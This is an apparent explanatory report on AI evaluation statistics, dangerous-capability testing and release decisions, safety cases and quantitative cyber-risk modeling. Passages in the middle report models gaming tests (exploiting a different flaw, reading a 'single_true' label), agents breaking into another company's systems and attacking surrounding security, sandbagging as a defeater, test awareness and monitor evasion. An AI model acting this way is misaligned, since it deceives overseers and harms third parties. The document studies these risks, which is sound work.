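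All these numbers are valid only if the tested letters represent the ones doctors will sign later. Suppose the vendor runs 3,000 letters for patients whose doses never changed, and all of them are clean. If 2% of real patients have a late change of dose, and the assistant copies the old dose every time without the doctor noticing, the real error rate is 2%, twenty times the bound the vendor calculated. Testing more letters of the same kind would not reveal this. A trial made up only of late changes would overstate the error rate, so the hospital would have to weight the trial's failure rate by how common such patients are before applying it to all letters.

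Correlated cases cause a different problem. A vendor could produce 3,000 drafts by running 60 records 50 times each, but if the assistant treats a record the same way every time, these drafts contain no more information than 60. Doctors create correlation as well, since one who never reads the medication list will miss the error in every letter. A standard approximation from survey statistics is:

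effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation within a group. If six doctors each review ten letters and r is 0.1, the 60 letters give as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the upper bound after a trial with no failures rises from 5% to roughly 9%. If the hospital could find 60 doctors, it would do better to have each of them review one letter.

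A test can also record zero errors because the grader missed them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who automate grading to validate it against human judgments on a representative sample. If the grader catches only 60% of serious errors, the bound after n clean cases is about 5/n instead of 3/n, and 60 clean letters no longer meet the hospital's requirement.

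### NIST's guidance on benchmark results

NIST published three documents in 2026 that bear on these calculations. It announced the first, the draft AI 800-2, in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST also asked for comments from people who use the reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists. The last part of the draft covers how to analyse and report results. According to Princeton University, it tells evaluators to qualify their claims and notes that assessments of high-stakes risks may focus on the best or worst behaviour instead of the average.

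The draft AI 200-2, from August, is closer to planning backwards. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building a customised assessment from an organisation's objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The comment period on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so the method may still change.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the statistical question of how far a result extends beyond the tested items. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. A hospital that tests on the 60 old letters needs generalized accuracy, because it wants to know about performance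 on next year's letters.

The distinction affects how certain a result is. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, explains that confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the chance that a different selection of questions would have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show that one is better at such questions in general. A buyer who picks the model with the higher score may be picking one that scored higher only because of which questions were selected.

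Evaluators can narrow these intervals by running each question several times or by using a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. The model gives more precise results but needs more assumptions. Neither method extends the result to a different kind of question, so generalized accuracy on letters from adult wards still doesn't apply to letters about children.

Whether to repeat questions or add new ones depends on where the variation in results comes from. In the NIST study, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the table questions produced more consistent results when repeated, but performance varied more from one question to another. An evaluator with a budget for more tests would probably learn more from new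 questions about tables, and would have more reason to repeat the logic problems.

The same distinction can change the hospital's decision. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that an AI agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. One agent can fail on the same tasks every time while another, equally accurate, fails unpredictably. If the assistant's errors all occur when the dose changed on the last day, the hospital can exclude those patients or have the prescribing system fill in the list. If a different letter fails each time the trial is run, the hospital has no group of patients to exclude and must either check every letter or reject the product.

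## How do AI developers tie tests of dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release?

The hospital can test what it fears directly, because ward doctors can sign trial letters without hurting anyone. A developer worried that its model might help someone attack a power grid has to give the model a safer substitute, called a proxy task, and infer from the result whether the model could help with a real attack.

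A developer starts with a threat model, which is a hazard scenario with a deliberate attacker. It identifies the step that holds the attacker back, because help with an easy step changes the risk little. It then chooses a test as a proxy for that step, sets a threshold, and decides which safeguards a model above the threshold needs. Somebody then has to judge whether the residual risk is low enough for release.

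### The sequence in one example

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains nearly the whole sequence for biological and chemical threats. The company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a High threshold and a Critical one. This is the sequence for High:

| Step | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice tries to create a known biological or chemical threat |
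| Limiting step | Practical laboratory skill, especially unwritten knowledge and fixing experiments that go wrong |
| Proxy | Four sets of questions about laboratory problems |
| Threshold | On three sets, roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reach; on the fourth, the score of the experts' most common answers |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse, software that blocks harmful answers, account bans, and separate access for vetted organisations |
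| Residual risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four sets:

| Questions about | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
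| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains Astra to decline many such questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. The third set has 60 questions, and the two scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and declined 16. The threshold is 48, so Astra would have reached it only if it could have correctly answered at least ten of the 16 it declined. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting all 16 as correct.

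Based on these results, OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, but says further studies in real laboratories might change its mind. It has not published a rule for how many passes are enough. OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models it released later in September, as High, although each scored above the threshold on only two of the four sets.

The weakest link is between the threat model and the threshold. The threat is a novice using a model, but the question sets compare the model with experts. OpenAI assumes that a model that can troubleshoot like an expert can also help a novice complete the work. To check this, researchers have to measure uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it.

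The Critical threshold concerns an expert who uses the model to develop something new, or a model that completes the whole process unaided. After a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, OpenAI listed five bottlenecks: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory work, operations and laboratory automation. Its four tests for the Critical threshold all concern novel design. Astra failed all four, so OpenAI concluded that the model needn't be treated as Critical. OpenAI concedes that choosing a passing threshold was difficult for three of the tests, and it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion depends on the attacker needing help with design. A model could fail all four tests and still greatly help an expert who already had a design but was stuck on the laboratory work. OpenAI says it is extending the tests to other routes.

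### What a fail and a pass can show

Failing an easy proxy test is good evidence that a model can't do the real task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw in well-protected software. A model that can't find flaws in small practice programs is very unlikely to manage it, but a model that finds them may still fail against the real target, which has far more code and better protection.

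This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be. Before any test, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model could do the real task. The last two columns show the chance they should assign after testing.

| Proxy | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of capability after a fail | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
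| Easy | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| The same proxy, years later | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 15% | 88% |

In the first row, a fail is almost conclusive evidence that the model can't do the real task, but a pass leaves the question open. In the second, models have improved so much that almost all of them pass, whether or not they could do the real task. Evaluators call such a test saturated. A fail would still be informative, but they will hardly ever see one, and they learn almost nothing from a pass. Passing the hard proxy is convincing evidence that a model can do the real task, but a model that fails it may still be able to.

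OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for its High cybersecurity threshold because they are saturated. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the four biology question sets.

A model's failure on a dangerous capability test is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. A model may do much better with different instructions, more time or better tools, so OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what Astra can do.

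A pass can be misleading too. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and exploited that instead. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one did, because a label in the test software contained "single_true".

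### The cyber decision on GPT-6 Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

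A developer can say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability when a model has passed the tests once used to show that models lacked it, but nobody has yet shown that the model can do the real task. Because of this uncertainty about Astra, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a model that takes actions with tools). The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and a security team can interrupt the model.

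On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that the model did meet the threshold. Its evidence ran from easy proxies to something close to the real task:

| Test | Result | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with 41 known flaws | 100% | Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training |
| An internal version with 20 newer flaws | Far more successful attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and two unknown flaws found | One browser component, outside a complete browser |
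| A real browser and a real operating system | Working attacks on both | Two targets, with results that outsiders can't check until the flaws are fixed |
| 226 challenges from Irregular, an outside security firm | 86 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against a fully hardened target |

The third row is the most important. OpenAI's experts supervised these tests for safety but gave Astra no ideas. After Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours, the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In this case, success against the easier target predicted success against the harder one.

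Whether all this amounts to "many" well-protected systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, so a sceptic could fairly argue that OpenAI applied the label early. Leaning towards the label still makes sense, because wrongly withholding it could leave attackers with a dangerous tool, which is worse than some delay for OpenAI and annoyed customers.

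The Critical label determined the conditions of release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. Other vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for such proof under the normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The model is therefore much more dangerous with Daybreak Blue access, and the safeguards depend on how well OpenAI vets the people who receive it.

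The safeguards also affect ordinary users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for an attack and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with security. People using ChatGPT may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task that runs through the API stops.

OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report. The system card summarizes that report for the public, leaving out details that could help attackers. It also gives no figure for the residual risk, so outsiders can see what OpenAI did but not how much risk it was willing to accept.

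GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September. OpenAI treats both as High in cybersecurity, below Critical, and gave them the previous generation's safeguards. It skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four of the easier question sets. This was sensible because a model that does worse on easier tasks is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

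More than a year earlier, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and a test of evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA. From these results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help its policy called ASL-3, so it released the model with the matching safeguards.

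Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model had probably crossed CB-1. It also reports that Anthropic has come to rely less on pass marks that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model saturated many of the tests, so Anthropic had to make judgement calls to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low.

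In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These conclusions are compatible because the help a model can give increases gradually, so it can be significant and still fall below the threshold.

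Some later decisions rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and reports on its Transparency Hub that it gave the model the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Such comparisons save work, but any mistake in the original judgement carries over to the next model. A comparison of overall capability can also miss a difference in one dangerous skill.

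Like OpenAI, Anthropic varies safeguards by user. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company releases in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

Like developers, defenders have decisions to make, but a bank can't tell which of its defences to strengthen from a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose a way of testing models at Google DeepMind that is meant to help with such decisions.

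They begin with the attack chain, a standard description of a cyberattack as a series of stages, from studying the target to acting inside it. They think AI matters mainly because it could make the stages that take the most time and effort much easier. In a hypothetical attack, three stages take a skilled person 2, 30 and 8 days. A model that does the first stage instantly reduces the total from 40 days to 38, while one that only shortens the second stage from 30 days to 10 cuts the total in half. A test is therefore most useful at the second stage, which is the bottleneck.

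The method has four steps:

1. Collect typical attack chains. The team used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Google's records of real incidents, and settled on seven types, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks, using data from past attacks and experts' estimates of what each stage costs.
3. Write tests for the bottlenecks that measure how much a model saves in time, skill or effort, and whether it can repeat the work on many targets.
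4. Run the tests and combine the savings into one score for the model.

The team compares its collection of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The collection has to change as attackers change their habits.

In the first trial, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. That model is long out of date, and so is the conclusion that AI mostly makes attackers faster without giving them new abilities. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected stages such as studying the target and avoiding detection, where models also showed promise. This finding may be less dated.

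The paper acknowledges that estimates of the resources a stage requires are subjective. The tests also measure whether a model solves a challenge, and estimating how many days that would save a real attacker takes further assumptions. These resources are still worth assessing, and OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that an attack requires. Irregular estimated that each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as one of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models.

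### What attackers have to do outside the laboratory

In the talk *Sandpaper Socks*, Shoemaker (2025), an adviser to Frontier Design, which runs evaluations of this kind, argues that scientific performance is necessary but not sufficient for measuring real risks. An attacker also has to avoid the police, choose a target and get there, and might prefer a less effective weapon because it is easier to hide. A test of only whether a model can help with the most lethal option could therefore cover something the attacker would never choose.

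Her company puts scientists and counterterrorism experts in the same small teams to work out how much effectiveness an attacker would give up to make a plan more feasible. Some of its exercises include science fiction novelists, to get the experts away from the scenarios they have discussed for decades.

Shoemaker offers no data, much of the work is confidential, and her examples are hypothetical, so the talk doesn't show how often these constraints would change an evaluator's conclusion. They could change it in either direction. A model that answers every laboratory question may add little to the risk if the attackers would be caught while buying equipment. But a model that fails the laboratory questions may still help with logistics, and a developer that tests only science would miss that.

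### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry began formally using the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument, which claims that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities and shows that the system lacks each of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops such an argument for cyberattacks. It splits the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, and it lists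 "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

One of their threat models involves a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise in security, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxies are capture-the-flag challenges, and the threshold is how well an apprentice does on them. In simplified form, the argument needs five claims:

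| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the threats that matter, including the easiest | Outside experts' review of the threat models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The challenges stand for the real step | Experiments and expert opinion | Evaluators under commercial pressure choose challenges that the model does badly on |
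| The threshold separates a non-expert from an apprentice | Scores of real people at both levels | People in a study lack a real attacker's motives |
| The system scored below the threshold | Test results and an independent review of them | Errors in how the testers ran or read the test |
| The testers got the best out of the system | Records of the methods they tried, including extra training | An attacker has better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

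The test result appears in the fourth row. The other four claims are assumptions about what the result means, and the developer has to support them separately.

In the template, each claim is either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities. If the five claims were independent and each were 90% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. If one failed, the system might still be safe, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is.

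The developer tests the easiest threats first, relying on the same asymmetry. Developers can't test in advance for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might happen too fast for these measures to prevent it, that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

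In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it doesn't cover all the scenarios or estimate how likely harm is. Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limit on risk in their safety case template, because they think numbers would suggest more rigour than evaluators can currently deliver.

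Once a model passes the proxies, the developer can't use them to make an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues mention two other arguments. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the harm even though the model has the ability. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave well even where it could do harm. OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra in effect combine the two, because the company is worried both about attackers using the model and about the model doing damage on its own.

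OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten such prompts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Refusals alone are therefore weak against repeated attempts, so OpenAI also bans suspicious accounts and uses monitors that can block an answer. Four outside firms attacked the model with these safeguards in place and found no trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, and it took measures against them.

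OpenAI built a trustworthiness test after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. The test gave models extremely hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in a simulation of everyday coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about 9% of cases, so it may behave better in tests than in use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

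Getting past a safeguard once proves that it can fail, but if testers try for a month without success, that shows only that they didn't find a way through with the skills and budget they had.

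## Can a test score be turned into an estimate of real-world risk?

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's test scores and described its safeguards but gave no figure for the residual risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy of capability thresholds can't produce one. Such a policy measures what an AI model can do, which is only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, how often they attack, and how well their victims defend themselves. Without an estimate of the harm before a safeguard is added, nobody can say how much the safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Assessing each capability separately can also miss a danger, since two capabilities that seem tolerable alone may together be enough for an attack.

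Aviation regulators set limits on the risk itself. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and engineers can compare a design with that figure. An AI developer that can't put a model's danger into numbers may still have good reason to restrict the model, but it can't show that the restriction is sufficient.

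### From a scenario to an annual loss

The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Divide each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the harm when attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
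5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different scores.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They described each attack by its actor, target and method, which allows hundreds of combinations. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would hardly help. Nine scenarios remained, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

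Each scenario has the same four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

This example uses invented numbers for one kind of attack:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
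| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Expected annual loss | $1.0 million | $2.16 million | 2.16 |

The loss more than doubles, even though no factor rises by more than half, because the increases multiply. The number of attempts grows by a factor of 1.44, which SaferAI's team calls volume uplift, and the chance that each one succeeds grows by a factor of 1.5, which it calls efficacy uplift. A defender who looked only at the chance of success would miss the 44% increase in attempts.

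A developer could also use these figures to put a value on a safeguard. AI adds $1.16 million a year to the loss. Suppose a safeguard denies attackers three-quarters of AI's help, and the added loss shrinks in proportion. The total annual loss would fall from $2.16 million to $1.29 million, so the safeguard would prevent $870,000 in losses a year. The $1 million baseline would remain because it comes from attackers who never needed AI.

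The nine published risk models can't support this calculation yet. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, either by getting past its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. The team says it could add a factor for access, but the first version of the models has the same gap that the team criticises in threshold policies. This version also omits any new defences that victims might adopt.

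Even the baseline takes some guesswork, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks, which leaves little direct evidence on how many attempts fail. Murray and colleagues used crime statistics, security firms' reports and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he disputed all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and honest mistakes with plausible reasoning behind them may be much harder to spot than deliberate errors.

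### From a benchmark score to the factors

The indicators are two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench asks the AI to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

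No dataset shows how a score on either benchmark relates to an outcome such as a ransomware gang's success rate. The researchers therefore picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They asked experts to imagine an AI model for which a given task was the hardest it could solve more than nine times out of ten, and to estimate the gang's success rate if it had full access to that model.

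The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and gave a second set of estimates. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms had ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a rationale. The team approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. To limit the work, the team skipped any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

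The experts' answers form a curve for each factor. In the invented example, the success rate might be 2% without useful AI, 2.4% if a model can solve only the easiest task, 3% if it can also solve the middle task and 5% if it can solve the hardest. A developer testing a new model can read the estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again. This is an advantage over a study of human attackers with and without AI, which researchers would have to repeat for each new model.

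But the curve depends on how well the benchmark represents the attack. For example, the team used the two benchmarks for phishing, although neither tests whether an AI can write a convincing email. It found no suitable alternative and assumed that general ability would carry over. It also tied each factor to only one benchmark, because asking about combinations of scores on both would multiply the number of questions.

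The estimates for "current" AI also go out of date. They represent October 2025, when the team treated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and OpenAI o3's 12.5% on BountyBench as the state of the art. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own set of capture-the-flag challenges because they were saturated. Because a curve drawn from such challenges ends at a perfect score, two models that solve them all get the same estimate, even if only one can break into a fully protected browser.

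### Combining steps and experts

An attack consists of several steps, and its probability of success depends on all of them. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving to other machines on the network. In each risk model, a tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every required tactic does.

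Multiplying the average success rates of the steps would underestimate how often attackers complete all of them, because an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each of two steps, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average is 50% at each step, and 50% × 50% gives 25%. But skilled attackers complete both steps 81% of the time and the others 1% of the time, so the true rate is 41%.

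The experts therefore estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. In this example, the second estimate should be 82%, since most of the gangs that get through the first step are skilled, and 50% × 82% gives the correct 41%. Looking back only one step is enough if an attack stops at its first failure, because success at one step then implies success at all the earlier ones. Real attackers change the order of steps and repeat some tactics, so the experts have to average over these variations in their heads.

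A Bayesian network combines these estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows connect quantities that affect one another, with probabilities attached. In this network, the arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the factors and from one step to the next. The scores account for some of the dependence between steps, since a more capable AI helps with several steps at once. No arrow leads from the probability of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

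In the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. Then it picks again. Keeping each expert's answers together matters because averaging them first hides disagreement. Imagine two experts who agree on the 120 attackers and the $50,000 in the example above:

| | Attempts per attacker | Probability of success | Expected annual loss |
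|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 2% | $1.20 million |
| Expert B | 14 | 4% | $3.36 million |
| Loss from the average of each factor | 12 | 3% | $2.16 million |
| Average of the two losses | – | – | $2.28 million |

The two averages are close. It is more useful to know that one expert's figure is nearly three times the other's, mostly because of the difference in success rate.

The resulting range covers uncertainty about the average loss, but not how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 successful attacks causes $100 million in damage. With about 43 successes a year, these attacks add $4.3 million to the expected annual loss, twice as much as all the ordinary attacks together, even though about 96 years out of 100 would have no such attack. Experts who think of a typical attack could easily leave out these extreme losses, and both SaferAI papers recommend modelling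 them separately.

### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated a higher expected loss with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The levels in this table are on a scale from amateurs (1) to the most capable states (5).

| Attacker's level | Attack | Estimated loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, with the largest increase |
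| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

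The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that solves every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor.

Human experts assessed the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

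The two lower estimates are a good reason to be careful with these simulated experts. They predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, and this can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team used this formula:

average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

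Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range of 2 to 100, which gives an average of 23.7. With AI, a simulated expert gives a best guess of 12 and a range of 8 to 20, which gives an average of 12.7. The narrower range cuts the average by almost half, even though the higher best guess implies that AI helps. Murray and colleagues name this effect as one cause of the lower estimates, so the results for espionage and large firms are weak evidence that AI hinders anyone. The effect could also have made some of the seven increases look too small.

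On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

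Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The nine human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. An expert should usually be less sure of an estimate that is far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and stated uncertainty was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

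The reported intervals show the middle half of the simulated results, not the likely range for the average. For the human experts, a minority of runs with huge losses pulled the average above the entire interval.

The team writes that it does "not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time". It considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. The caution about exact numbers is clearly right, since two ways of consulting experts can give results that differ tenfold. The comparisons are also doubtful for the eight simulated scenarios, because narrow ranges alone may have turned a small increase into a decrease.

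### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A developer that wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful answers doesn't need a model of criminal gangs. Yu and colleagues propose a much simpler adjustment:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of such requests

The refusal rate comes from a benchmark, and the prevalence is the share of real requests that fall in the same category. The hospital would similarly weight its trial's failure rate by how many patients have a late change of dose.

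The paper illustrates the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from the safety benchmark AIR 2024, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Expected frequency | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 1 |
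| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 1,150 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, where the results fit the formula. The main table swaps both the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content. Applying the formula to its rates would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. With either set of rates, sexual content is by far the most frequent failure.

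The refusal rates all look fairly high, but the last column varies by a factor of about 1,000. A developer trying to reduce the number of unwanted answers would start with sexual content, but it might start elsewhere if it wanted to reduce harm, because the formula leaves out severity. If one bad answer about self-harm did more than about 1,050 times as much damage as one sexual answer, self-harm would be the bigger problem despite its single case in 100,000.

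The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests. Real users may word their requests more innocently than benchmark writers do, or try again after a refusal. WildChat's users may also differ from those of the product being assessed, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Not every answer in a risky category is harmful.

Yu and colleagues go on to add severity in an example about copyright. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests, or 3.65 million requests a year. The other figures are:

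- About 1% of requests use a known trick for getting past safeguards.
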